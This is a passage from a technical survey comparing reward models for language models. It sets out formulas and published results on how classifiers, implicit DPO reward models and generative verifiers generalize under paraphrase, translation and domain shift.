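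Even then, a correct verdict does not guarantee a correct rationale. In another published example, a woman spends four hours writing a song, two hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the question is what share of her time went into editing. The solution correctly adds up 7.5 hours but divides 90 by 7.5 and gets 12%. The classifier scored this solution 0.84, and the reasoning verifier scored it 0.25. One of the verifier's rationales identified the mixed-up units, but it also marked the previous step as wrong for not converting minutes into hours, even though that step had converted them.

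### From correct solutions to preferred answers

Mathematics suits a verifier that works through steps, but it is less clear that the advantage extends to general questions. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) tested this with preference data in *Generative Reward Models*. All their judges started from the same chat model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The generative ones read two answers together and named the better one, either immediately or after writing a rationale.

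The model generated most of the rationales used to train it. It judged each training pair, and Mahan and colleagues sorted its rationales by whether they had led to the choice in the dataset. They fine-tuned one version on the successful rationales by next-token prediction and trained another with DPO, which makes a successful rationale more probable relative to an unsuccessful one. For a third version, they showed the model the right choice in advance, asked it to explain that choice, and fine-tuned it on the explanations.

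The table shows accuracies in percent after training on UltraFeedback, where the preferences concern general instructions. The rationale-writing judges each cast 32 votes.

| Judge | UltraFeedback (familiar) | RewardBench (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge with rationales, no training | 67.8 | 77.8 |
| Direct verifier | 73–74 | 78.9 |
| Reasoning verifier, fine-tuned on successful rationales | 67.4 | 77.1 |
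| Reasoning verifier, DPO on successful and unsuccessful rationales | 73.9 | 81.9 |
| Reasoning verifier, fine-tuned on explanations of the known choice | 73.2 | 69.5 |

A Bradley–Terry classifier also reached 73 to 74% on the familiar data, but it fell behind the direct verifier on RewardBench. This is better evidence for the view than the mathematics results, because the direct verifier writes no reasoning and still generalized better than the classifier. The direct verifier reads both answers together, while a Bradley–Terry classifier scores each one separately, but this difference may not fully explain the result. Mahan and colleagues also trained PairRM, a classifier that compares two answers side by side, and the direct verifier beat it too.

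Training on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic, produced much larger differences between the judges. On familiar pairs, the classifiers scored about 94%, against 90.2% for the DPO-trained reasoning verifier. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, the reasoning verifier scored 87.2% and the direct verifier 70.8%. The Bradley–Terry classifier scored below the 50% expected by chance, so it must have learned some cue that predicted the better answer in UltraInteract but the worse one in RewardBench. The reasoning verifier generalized less well to the other RewardBench questions, where it scored 75.0%, three points below the untrained prompted judge.

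Two results complicate the conclusion that next-token prediction explains the gains. Fine-tuning on successful rationales is the purest form of next-token prediction, but doing so on UltraFeedback barely changed the model's performance. The large gains came from DPO, which developers also use to train policies but which learns by contrasting good examples with bad ones. Voting also contributed, since using one rationale per comparison instead of 32 lowers the DPO-trained verifier's RewardBench score from 81.9% to 78.5%, about the same as the direct verifier's.

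The last row of the table shows more strongly that a model can write its judgments token by token and still generalize badly. Training the model to explain the known choice taught it to judge familiar pairs but left it eight points below the untrained judge on unfamiliar ones. After training on UltraInteract, the same method scored 90.8% on familiar data and 58.2% on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the explanations were unlike anything the model would write when it doesn't know the right choice. They also trained this version with a learning rate 20 times that of the other judges, which may have damaged more of what the model knew before.

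### A comparison without written reasoning

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of a classifier with a direct verifier. They trained both from the same Llama model on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large preference dataset. The classifier used the Bradley–Terry loss. The verifier read a prompt and both answers and learned to write "A" if the first answer was better and "B" if the second was. In tests, the verifier judged every pair in both orders, and they averaged the results to cancel out any preference for the first or second position. The accuracies below, in percent, include a second unfamiliar test, HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

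| Model and judge | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | RewardBench (unfamiliar) | HHH-Alignment (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, classifier | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| 8 billion parameters, direct verifier | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| 3 billion parameters, classifier | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| 3 billion parameters, direct verifier | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |

At both sizes, the classifier did better than the verifier on familiar data but worse on unfamiliar data. This crossover rules out the simple explanation that the classifier was poorly trained. Lin and colleagues found a similar crossover with Gemma-7B, but there the classifier generalized better.

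*RRC* (2026) reports a similar advantage in ranking for a generative reward model over a classifier trained on the same preferences, again starting from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. But the generative model was only marginally better as a source of rewards for reinforcement learning.

Why should the verifier generalize better? Wang and colleagues suggest that the Bradley–Terry loss gives a strong signal that a well-trained language model can easily overfit. The verifier has a noisier task, because every training example contains an instruction and two answers in one long text, and the extra variety might force it to learn more general features. Their own algebra makes it hard to blame the loss alone. It concerns *label smoothing*, a technique that tells the model to put a small share $\epsilon$ of its probability on the wrong label. If the first answer is better, and "A" and "B" share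 all the probability, the verifier's loss is

$$-(1-\epsilon)\log\pi(\text{A})-\epsilon\log\pi(\text{B})=-\log\sigma(Z_A-Z_B)+\epsilon\,(Z_A-Z_B)$$

where $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ are the logits of the two letters. The first term on the right is the Bradley–Terry loss, with logits in place of scores. The second term penalizes a large margin. Without it, the loss would keep falling as the margin grew. With $\epsilon=0.1$ the loss is lowest when the model gives "A" a probability of 0.9, which means a margin of about 2.2, and any greater confidence raises the loss again.

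The verifier in the table was trained without label smoothing, so $\epsilon$ was zero and only the Bradley–Terry term remained. The classifier and verifier therefore minimized the same function of a margin but still generalized differently. This is evidence that the choice of loss doesn't explain generalization. But it also weakens the claim that a *non-discriminative* objective did better, since the verifier was trained to rank pairs too. The two still differ in their output layer and instruction, and the verifier reads both answers before it assigns either logit. Wang and colleagues did not train a classifier that reads both answers, so they can't separate the effects of these differences.

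Regularizing the classifier gave a little support to the overfitting explanation. Adding a next-token loss to the Bradley–Terry loss raised the larger classifier's RewardBench score from 74.1% to 77.4%, closing more than half of its gap to the verifier. But the same change lowered the smaller classifier's score from 72.8% to 71.2%, so if overfitting explains the gap, this regularization doesn't reliably fix it.

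GRAM is a more elaborate verifier. It first learns to write pairs of answers without preference labels, then learns to choose between them with label smoothing. At 8 billion parameters it scored 85.1% on RewardBench and 70.4% on familiar data, beating the plain classifier on both. Learning to write answers contributed more than label smoothing did. Label smoothing alone raised the plain verifier's RewardBench score by only 0.7 points, whereas removing the first stage lowered GRAM's by 3.9.

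The pattern carried over to best-of-N. Wang and colleagues used the reward models to choose among up to 244 answers from a Llama model, then scored the chosen answers with two other classifiers. One was trained on Unified-Feedback. The other was trained on preferences closer to the test questions and served as the standard of true quality. The plain classifier's choices scored well on the first but poorly on the second. The good scores could partly reflect a similarity between two classifiers trained on the same sort of data. Similarity between classifiers can't explain the poor scores, because the standard of true quality was a classifier too.

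### More subjects and longer solutions

Most of these comparisons use mathematics or general chat. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) compared classifiers and reasoning verifiers in 14 subjects. It trained two versions of each, one that judges a whole solution and one that judges it step by step. All four started from the same base models. The training questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, wrote the rationales.

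The reasoning verifier that judged whole solutions was the most robust of the four, with gains in every subject. This extends the result of Zhang and colleagues well beyond mathematics. But the verifiers had trained on all 14 subjects, so the test was only partly new to them. The new material was solutions from other language models and separate science, medical and law exams. The reasoning verifier also averaged ten rationales per solution and had trained on text written by QwQ-32B, so it had much the same advantages over the classifier as in the earlier study.

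The step-by-step reasoning verifier was not competitive. Lee and colleagues trace this partly to long solutions, where errors accumulate. A hypothetical verifier that wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, will approve a correct 10-step solution 82% of the time but a correct 50-step solution only 36% of the time. The step-by-step verifier also stops at the first mistake, so it cannot credit a solution that later corrects itself. Its training data was another problem. A language model had labelled the steps, with some errors, and the filter kept only rationales that agreed with those labels. That left about 94,000 rationales, compared with 172,000 for the verifier of whole solutions, and changed the mix of short and long solutions.

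Step-by-step verifiers have done better elsewhere. Liu and colleagues list results by Khalifa and colleagues in which such a verifier beat a classifier built from the same base model. It scored about 73% on unfamiliar physics questions, against the classifier's 64%, and about 66% on unfamiliar coding problems, against 62%. Lee and colleagues also found that generative verifiers beat classifiers in mathematics, where people had labelled the steps. Label quality may therefore decide whether a step-by-step verifier beats a classifier.

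The base model can be just as important. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human preferences, trained its classifier from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Training a generative reward model from the same starting point by reinforcement learning failed, and it worked only after a switch to a related model that already reasoned before it answered. The two reward models therefore differ in their base as well as their form. A generative verifier that writes rationales depends on skills that its base model may lack and that a classifier does not need.

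### Misspelled, reworded and translated inputs

A robust judge should also give the same verdict when an input changes in ways that don't matter. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested 26 existing reward models for this: 21 classifiers, two implicit reward models and three generative models. They changed the prompts in five ways, including adding typos and irrelevant web links, and the answers in five ways, including substituting synonyms, adding length, applying Markdown formatting and translating the text.

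For each pair, they computed the model's confidence in the preferred answer, $\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$, before and after the change. They divided the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops to get an effect size, which can reflect a loss of confidence even when the model still prefers the right answer. To test whether the effect could be due to chance, they randomly flipped the signs of the individual drops many times and checked how often the result was at least as large as the observed one.

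No family of models was robust throughout. On chat questions, only four of the 26 models, three classifiers and an implicit reward model, showed no significant drop under any of the ten changes. Each of the three generative models had at least two significant drops. Changes to the answers did more harm than changes to the prompts, and models of all kinds were more robust on mathematics and code than on chat and safety. This last difference matters because much of the evidence above comes from mathematics.

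The audit is a poor test of the families themselves because Zang and colleagues used existing models that differed in size and training data. The generative models were also general chat models, so they were in effect prompted judges rather than trained verifiers. One pair is more closely matched, since the audit includes both Qwen3-8B as a generative judge and a Skywork classifier built from the same model. The table gives their effect sizes on chat questions, where a positive number means a loss of confidence and a negative number means a gain.

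| Change to the answers | Qwen3-8B as a judge | Skywork classifier built from Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.109 | 0.347 |
| Translation | 0.141 | 0.435 |
| Extra length | 0.206 | −0.197 |
| Markdown formatting | 0.166 | −0.107 |

The classifier's confidence fell about three times as much as the generative judge's when the wording or language changed, which fits the view that classifiers depend more on familiar surface features. Only the generative judge's confidence fell when the answers became longer or gained Markdown formatting. The comparison covers a single pair of models, and the classifier had preference training that the generative judge lacked. Even so, it suggests that robustness depends on the kind of change as well as on whether the judge is a classifier or generative.

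## The case that what matters is how the reward is read from the model

A classifier and an implicit reward model generalize differently even when they share a base model, preference data and the Bradley–Terry loss, so a discriminative loss alone does not explain why classifiers generalize well. Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the reward is read from the language model. A classifier computes the reward from a hidden state that represents the whole answer, whereas an implicit reward model computes it from the probabilities of the answer's individual tokens. On this view, implicit reward models depend too much on particular words and lose accuracy when a familiar meaning is worded in an unfamiliar way.

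### Verifying without learning to generate

Razin and colleagues begin with the rival explanation, the generation–verification gap, on which an implicit reward model is less accurate because it has to learn to write correct answers as well as recognize them. They prove that it has no need to. Let $C(x)$ be the set of correct answers to a prompt $x$, and call a reward model a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it scores every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one. An implicit reward model can meet this standard even if, for every prompt,

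$$\pi(C(x)\mid x)\;\le\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C(x)\mid x)\,e^{\delta/\beta}$$

The proof constructs such a model by multiplying the reference model's probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, then rescaling all the probabilities so that they add up to one. The rescaling affects all answers to a prompt equally, so correct answers get a reward exactly $\delta$ higher than incorrect ones. If the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.4, the new model solves it about 55 times in a billion, because $e^4\approx55$. It ranks every correct solution above every incorrect one but still almost never writes a correct one. This is possible because the implicit reward depends only on how much an answer's probability changes from the reference model.

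The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that training would find it. Razin and colleagues therefore ran a test with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route only requires confirming that the graph has an edge between each point and the next. Finding one is much harder on large graphs, unless P = NP. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on 1,000 graphs with ten points each, pairing a correct route with an incorrect one. On 200 new graphs, the implicit reward model ranked 99.3% of the pairs correctly and the classifier ranked 98.0% correctly. They also had the implicit reward model write one route for each training and test graph, and none was a Hamiltonian cycle.

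The complete absence of correct routes does not show that generation failed to improve. A random ordering of ten points traces one particular cycle about once in 180,000 attempts, so even a policy ten times better than chance would probably fail on all 1,200 graphs. The result is therefore compatible with the theorem, which allows some improvement in generation. The experiment does show that an implicit reward model can learn to verify almost perfectly without becoming a usable generator.

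This removes one reason to expect implicit reward models to be inaccurate. It does not show that classifiers and implicit reward models need equal amounts of data, because 1,000 graphs were plenty for both. Shi and colleagues studied how much data each needs. Razin and colleagues accept that the gap may help explain why policies trained with DPO do worse than policies trained on a classifier's scores. They deny only that it explains the difference in accuracy between the two reward models.

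### How one training step changes the rewards

To find another cause, Razin and colleagues worked out how a training step on one preference pair changes the reward for an answer outside the training data. They assumed the hidden states stay fixed and training changes only the last layer. In a classifier, that layer is a list of weights $u$. In an implicit reward model, it is the output matrix $U$, which has one row $U_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary.

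The classifier's case takes two lines. Write $h^+$ and $h^-$ for the hidden states after the preferred and the rejected answer, and $g=\sigma(r(x,y^-)-r(x,y^+))$ for the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong ordering. The gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to $u$ is $-g\,(h^+-h^-)$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ adds $\eta g\,(h^+-h^-)$ to the weights. An unseen answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$, with hidden state $\bar h$, then changes its reward by

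$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{class}}(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\,g\,\langle \bar h,\;h^+-h^-\rangle$$

The reward rises if the unseen answer's hidden state is more closely aligned with the preferred answer's than with the rejected answer's. The answer's tokens affect the reward only through the hidden state. Hidden states in trained language models tend to reflect meaning, so an answer can gain reward even if it shares no words with the preferred answer.

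For the implicit reward model, each token contributes separately. The logit of a token $v$ is $\langle U_v,h\rangle$, where $h$ is the hidden state just before the token. The gradient of the log probability of the $k$-th token with respect to $U$ is therefore

$$\nabla_U\log\pi(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})=\big(e_{y_k}-\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)\,h_k^{\top}$$

Here $e_{y_k}$ is a list with a 1 for the actual token and 0 for all others, $\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})$ is the list of next-token probabilities, and $h_k$ is the hidden state before the token. The training step moves $U$ along the sum of these gradients for the preferred answer, minus the sum for the rejected one. Multiplying by the gradient of the unseen answer's reward gives, apart from terms of order $\eta^2$,

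$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{impl}}(\bar x,\bar y)\approx\eta g\beta^2\Big(\sum_{k,l}\rho_{k,l}(y^+)\langle\bar h_k,h^+_l\rangle-\sum_{k,l}\rho_{k,l}(y^-)\langle\bar h_k,h^-_l\rangle\Big)$$

The sums pair every token of the unseen answer with every token of the training answers, and each pair has its own coefficient:

$$\rho_{k,l}(y)=\mathbb{1}[\bar y_k=y_l]-\pi(\bar y_k\mid x,y_{<l})-\pi(y_l\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})+\langle\pi(\cdot\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k}),\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<l})\rangle$$

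If the two tokens are the same, the coefficient is positive and the effect resembles the classifier's. If they differ, it can be negative. Suppose that in two similar contexts, a policy gives "yes" and "certainly" a probability of 0.4 each and spreads the rest thinly over other words. Where both answers use "yes", the coefficient is about 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.52. Where the preferred training answer has "yes" and the unseen answer has "certainly", it is about −0.4 − 0.4 + 0.32 = −0.48, so the training step that raises the reward of "yes" lowers the reward of "certainly". This can happen with synonyms because they often fit the same place in a sentence, where raising the probability of one takes probability from the other.

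### A paraphrase in two dimensions

An invented example with two-number hidden states shows the difference. A prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the training data prefers "yes" to "no". The test pair is "certainly" and "nope", neither of which appears in the training data. The hidden states after the four answers are (1, 0.2) for "yes", (−1, 0.2) for "no", (0.9, 0.4) for "certainly" and (−0.8, 0.3) for "nope".

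The classifier starts with weights of zero, so $g$ is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step adds 0.1 × 0.5 × (2, 0) = (0.1, 0) to the weights. "Yes" now scores 0.1 and "no" scores −0.1. "Certainly" scores 0.09 and "nope" scores −0.08, so the classifier already ranks the new pair correctly.

The implicit reward model predicts its one-word answer from the hidden state after the prompt, which is the same for all four words. The difference between the log probabilities of "yes" and "no" depends only on their two rows of the output matrix, because the softmax's normalizing term cancels. Training therefore changes only those two rows, not the rows for "certainly" and "nope". The log probabilities of "certainly" and "nope" can still change, since all probabilities must add up to one, but both change by the same amount. Their rewards both start at zero and stay equal however long training continues.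 The hidden states *after* these two words clearly separate agreement from disagreement, but the implicit reward model never uses them.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version for single-token training answers, assuming both kinds of reward model can fit the training data. The implicit reward model's accuracy is exactly 0.5 on pairs of unseen tokens throughout training. The classifier eventually ranks correctly every pair that the *maximum-margin separator* ranks correctly. This separator is the shortest weight vector that scores every preferred training answer at least 1 above its rejected partner. The guarantee for the classifier therefore depends on the quality of the base model's hidden states. The implicit reward model's problem is with new answers rather than new prompts. According to Razin and colleagues, Im and Li had proved under similar conditions that implicit reward models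 can generalize to new prompts when the answers stay the same.

### Saying yes in other words

Real answers are longer than one token, and training normally changes the whole network, so Razin and colleagues tested the prediction on short sentences and trained every layer. Their prompts ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four preferred answers by hand that agree, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four rejected ones that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". They trained both kinds of reward model from four small language models on 80 prompts, then tested them on reworded answers such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

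Both the classifiers and the implicit reward models ranked all the original answers correctly, even on 40 new prompts. On the reworded answers, the classifiers' accuracy was still 1, but the implicit reward models' accuracy fell to 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on the new ones. Other learning rates and values of $\beta$ produced similar results.

An accuracy of 0.02 is far worse than guessing, so the implicit reward models had learned to prefer the wrong reworded answer. Negative coefficients can cause such a reversal. The choice of sentences may have made it worse, because two of the four rejected training answers begin with "My", and so do both of the reworded answers that agree. A model that had learned to give "My" a lower score would tend to get these pairs wrong. It would still be relying on a token rather than on meaning, but ordinary paraphrases are unlikely to cause failures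 this extreme.

The classifiers' success also matches the theory. Razin and colleagues computed the maximum-margin separator from the hidden states of the original answers before any reward-model training. It ranked all the reworded pairs correctly in models already tuned to follow instructions, and about 97% of them in the other models. So the hidden states already contained the information needed to recognize the paraphrases.

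### Chat and mathematics

In the larger experiments, Razin and colleagues trained a classifier and an implicit reward model from each of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used either 2,000 pairs of chat answers from UltraFeedback or 1,000 pairs of mathematics solutions from RewardMATH. Both kinds of reward model reached roughly the same training loss and ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly, so they had learned the training data about equally well.

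GPT-4.1 wrote the paraphrases and translations for the token-level shift in chat, and was told to keep as little of the original wording as possible in the paraphrases. The researchers read 40 of the paraphrases and found that 39 kept the meaning. The table shows average accuracies in percent.

| Training data | Test | Classifier | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Familiar | 75.2 | 64.6 |
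| Chat | Token-level shift | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Domain shift (mathematics and code) | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Familiar | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Token-level shift (RewardBench mathematics) | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Domain shift (chat and code) | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The strongest support comes from mathematics. Classifiers and implicit reward models were equally good on familiar solutions, but on RewardBench's mathematics questions the classifiers stayed nearly perfect while the implicit reward models fell to chance. The test also uses new problems and may include new kinds of mistakes, so more than the wording changed.

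The chat results fit the explanation less well. The classifiers led by 10.6 points on familiar answers and 10.8 on paraphrases, but by only 5.0 on Spanish translations and 2.9 on French ones. If dependence on wording caused the gap, the gap should grow when the wording changes. Razin and colleagues reply that familiar test answers are already a kind of token-level shift, because they resemble the training answers in meaning but use different words. That could explain why implicit reward models did worse on familiar chat, but not why thorough rewording failed to widen the gap.

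The order reversed when the models were tested on a different domain from the one they were trained on. After chat training, the implicit reward models scored 73.7% on RewardBench's mathematics questions against the classifiers' 51.3%, and 83.0% on code against 75.4%. The two kinds of model were level on RewardMATH. After mathematics training, the implicit reward models again did better on code, by 74.0% to 60.4%, while both kinds scored slightly below chance on chat. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that implicit reward models generalize badly because they have to learn to generate, since writing correct code is no easier than writing a good chat answer. They also qualify Lin and colleagues' finding that classifiers do better on unfamiliar data.

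Razin and colleagues leave the reason for the reversal open. A clue is that the implicit reward models scored 73.7% on RewardBench mathematics after training on chat, but only 51.5% after training on mathematics. If they had learned to recognize correct mathematics, training on mathematics should have produced the higher score. Some surface feature of the solutions may have led the models to prefer correct ones after chat training but not after mathematics training, though nobody has tested this.

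The researchers tested two other explanations, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on chat. An implicit reward model depends on hidden states throughout the answer, while a classifier uses only the last one, so they built a classifier that averages the hidden states of all the answer's tokens. They also built an implicit reward model without a reference model. Neither change removed the pattern. Swamy and colleagues had found that token-wise scoring and the reference model each reduced accuracy on summaries, and both may still contribute to the gap. But the averaging classifier shows that using every position in the answer does not do much harm if the reward is computed from hidden states.

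### Direct verifiers side with the classifiers

A direct verifier has the same output matrix as an implicit reward model and learns by next-token prediction. If either feature caused the implicit reward model's problems, the verifier should have them too. The derivation predicts that the verifier won't, because it takes the answer as input and predicts only the verdict.

Razin and colleagues trained direct verifiers to reduce $-\log\pi(\text{Yes}\mid x,y^+,I)-\log\pi(\text{No}\mid x,y^-,I)$, where $I$ is the question whether the answer is correct. If the hidden states again stay fixed, one step changes the score of an unseen answer by

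$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{direct}}(\bar x,\bar y)\approx\eta\,\pi(\text{Yes}\mid\bar x,\bar y,I)\,\big(\gamma^+\langle\bar h,h^+\rangle+\gamma^-\langle\bar h,h^-\rangle\big)$$

The hidden states here are those after the question $I$. The coefficients $\gamma^+$ and $\gamma^-$ depend on the probabilities of the possible verdicts, and no term compares the tokens of one answer with those of another. Suppose the untrained model gives "Yes" and "No" a probability of 0.5 each for every answer. Then $\gamma^+$ is 0.5 and $\gamma^-$ is −0.5, and the formula becomes

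$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{direct}}(\bar x,\bar y)\approx0.25\,\eta\,\langle\bar h,\;h^+-h^-\rangle$$

This is the classifier's formula with 0.25 in place of $g$. With the hidden states from the two-dimensional example, one step raises the score of "certainly" by 0.045 and lowers that of "nope" by 0.04. The match is not always this close, because the coefficient $\gamma^-$ can be positive, in which case resembling a rejected answer raises the score. This can happen only if the model puts some of its probability on words other than "Yes" and "No".

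In the experiment with short sentences, the direct verifiers ranked the reworded answers perfectly, as the classifiers had. Razin and colleagues then repeated the chat and mathematics experiments with direct verifiers built from the same six language models. The next table gives the percentage accuracies for each test set.

| Test set | Chat training: classifier | Chat training: direct verifier | Chat training: implicit | Maths training: classifier | Maths training: direct verifier | Maths training: implicit |
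|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 54.0 | 47.5 |
| Paraphrased | 68.7 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 53.0 | 43.3 |
| French | 64.5 | 66.0 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 55.2 | 47.5 |
| Spanish | 66.2 | 67.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 54.8 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 56.5 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.9 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 49.7 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 91.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 78.6 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 64.5 | 74.0 |

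After chat training, the direct verifiers were within four points of the classifiers on every test set. Each set has only 200 pairs, so differences of two or three points mean little. The verifiers also shared the classifiers' weaknesses. On RewardBench mathematics, both were at chance after chat training, more than 20 points behind the implicit reward models. On code, the implicit reward models beat both, whichever data they had trained on. These shared weaknesses make a common mechanism more likely than shared strengths would, because two judges could do well on the same tests for different reasons.

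After mathematics training, the direct verifiers were seven points less accurate than the classifiers on RewardBench mathematics, though still 40 points more accurate than the implicit reward models. On chat, they were five to seven points more accurate than the classifiers, but little better than chance. They also gave the chat answers similar scores. Across all the unfamiliar domains, the average difference between two answers' scores was 0.25 standard deviations for the direct verifiers, compared with 0.76 for the classifiers and 0.60 for the implicit reward models. On the familiar tests and under token-level shifts, the difference was larger for both classifiers and direct verifiers than for implicit reward models.

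Wang and colleagues' direct verifiers had a clearer lead over classifiers than Razin and colleagues' verifiers did. This may be partly because Wang's verifiers read both answers in a pair together, while Razin's scored one answer at a time, which is closer to what a classifier does.

The implicit reward model has the classifier's loss and the direct verifier has the policy's output layer, yet it is the direct verifier that generalizes like the classifier. So neither the loss nor the output layer predicts which of the three kinds of reward model generalize alike. The classifier and the direct verifier both read the answer's tokens as input, whereas the implicit reward model has to predict them. Swamy and colleagues' argument also implies that direct verifiers should generalize like classifiers, but it gives no reason for implicit reward models to do better on code. The results under domain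 shift therefore favour Razin and colleagues' account, or at least one in which the implicit reward model is weak only under certain kinds of change.

### Where the explanation runs out

The formulas describe models whose hidden states stay fixed. When training changes the whole network, the same terms remain, but there are also new ones that depend on the architecture and are harder to interpret. These additional terms don't seem to cancel the effect, since the experiments trained every parameter and mostly agreed with the predictions. The theorem about unseen tokens assumes single-token answers. Longer answers share many tokens with the training data and, as expected, implicit reward models did better than chance on ordinary chat.

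None of the language models had more than 8 billion parameters, and none of the verifiers wrote out reasoning. A reasoning verifier must generate the tokens of its check before it gives a verdict, so the derivation for direct verifiers covers only the verdict. In slides about the work, Razin and colleagues list language-model judges among the subjects that still need study.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) later confirmed the gap on a different kind of test, which gave reward models four answers in different styles and a prompt that suited only one of them. A classifier built from Tulu 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, ranked 62.7% of pairs of answers correctly, compared with 55.4% for a DPO-trained model with the same base. The classifier picked the best of the four answers 39.3% of the time and the DPO-trained model 31.1%, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The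 test reworded the prompts but not the answers, so it provides little evidence about whether the wording of answers causes the gap.

A more direct challenge comes from Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, who kept the log ratio as the reward and changed what it learns to represent. They wanted reward models that can find the wrong step in a solution. The usual loss constrains only the total reward of a complete answer, so it leaves open which tokens the reward comes from. In Tim's cable problem, a low total could come from the mistaken "8" or equally from the word "Netflix". Gao and colleagues instead averaged the log ratio over the first $t$ tokens,

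$$\bar v(t)=\frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

and trained this average at every $t$ to predict whether the finished solution would be correct. The labels were still only "correct" or "incorrect" for whole solutions.

The training solutions marked their steps with tags such as "assess" and "verify", while the solutions in the test, ProcessBench, used another format. With a Qwen3 model of 0.6 billion parameters, the F1 score for locating errors was 27.8 for a DPO-trained implicit reward model, 39.1 for the new version and 38.2 for an explicit reward model. With 8 billion parameters, the scores in the same order were 42.4, 45.6 and 45.3, so the new version improved much less on DPO. When the 8-billion-parameter reward models instead chose among complete solutions in the familiar format, they were almost equally accurate, at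 46.7, 46.8 and 47.3%. Gao and colleagues conclude that the log ratio is not inherently unsuitable as a reward. Under the usual training, taking a reward from token probabilities evidently makes a model vulnerable to changes of format, but a loss that supervises every part of the answer can remove much of that weakness.

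## Whether a generative verifier is a classifier, a policy or both

Direct verifiers have the output layer of a policy and learn by next-token prediction, yet they generalize much like classifiers. This may count against the idea that reward models generalize because they learn to discriminate, depending on what "discriminative" means. Researchers use the word to describe a type of statistical model, loss or output layer, and a judge can be discriminative in one of these senses but not the others.

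### Three meanings of "discriminative"

The oldest meanings of "discriminative" and "generative" come from statistics. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) calls a classifier discriminative if it models the probability of a label given an input, or maps inputs directly to labels. A generative classifier models the joint probability of inputs and labels, then uses Bayes' rule to find the most likely label. For example, a discriminative spam filter learns which features of an email indicate spam. A generative one learns what spam and ordinary email look like, then computes which label is more probable for a new email.

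Ng and Jordan cite the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice to solve a classification problem directly and never solve a more general problem first. Lin and colleagues' conjecture that judging answers is easier to learn than writing them resembles this advice. Ng and Jordan showed that the advice can fail when data is scarce. They compared logistic regression, which is discriminative, with naive Bayes, a generative classifier that draws the same kind of boundary between classes. With unlimited data, logistic regression is at least as accurate. But with $n$ input features, and under suitable conditions, naive Bayes comes close to its own best accuracy after on the order of $\log n$ examples, while logistic regression may need on the order of $n$. With 1,000 features, ignoring constants, that is about 7 examples against 1,000.

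In work on reward models, "discriminative" more often describes a loss that contrasts good answers with bad ones. The Bradley–Terry loss compares the answers within each pair, and binary cross-entropy separates good from bad across a collection of labelled answers. The word can also describe an architecture, as when *GRAM-R$^2$* (2025) defines discriminative reward models as those that score answers with a classification architecture, which in practice means a dedicated scoring layer.

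Minka (2005), in *Discriminative models, not discriminative training*, objected to describing a way of training as discriminative. Suppose someone takes a generative model of an input $s$ and a label $z$, and adjusts its parameters only to predict the label. Minka argues that this person has changed the model rather than the training method. The new model is

$$q(s,z)=p(z\mid s,\theta)\,p(s\mid\theta')$$

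where $\theta$ predicts labels from inputs and a separate set of parameters, $\theta'$, describes the inputs. Nothing ties $\theta'$ to $\theta$, so the description of the inputs has no effect on the predicted labels. Forcing the two sets to be equal brings back the generative model. Bishop and Lasserre (2007) take the same view and use it to build models between the two extremes.

This helps to place the implicit reward model, which has the form of a generative classifier. Let $z=1$ mean that the answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is correct. Bayes' rule then gives

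$$\log p(z=1\mid x,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x,z=1)}{p(y\mid x)}+\log p(z=1\mid x)$$

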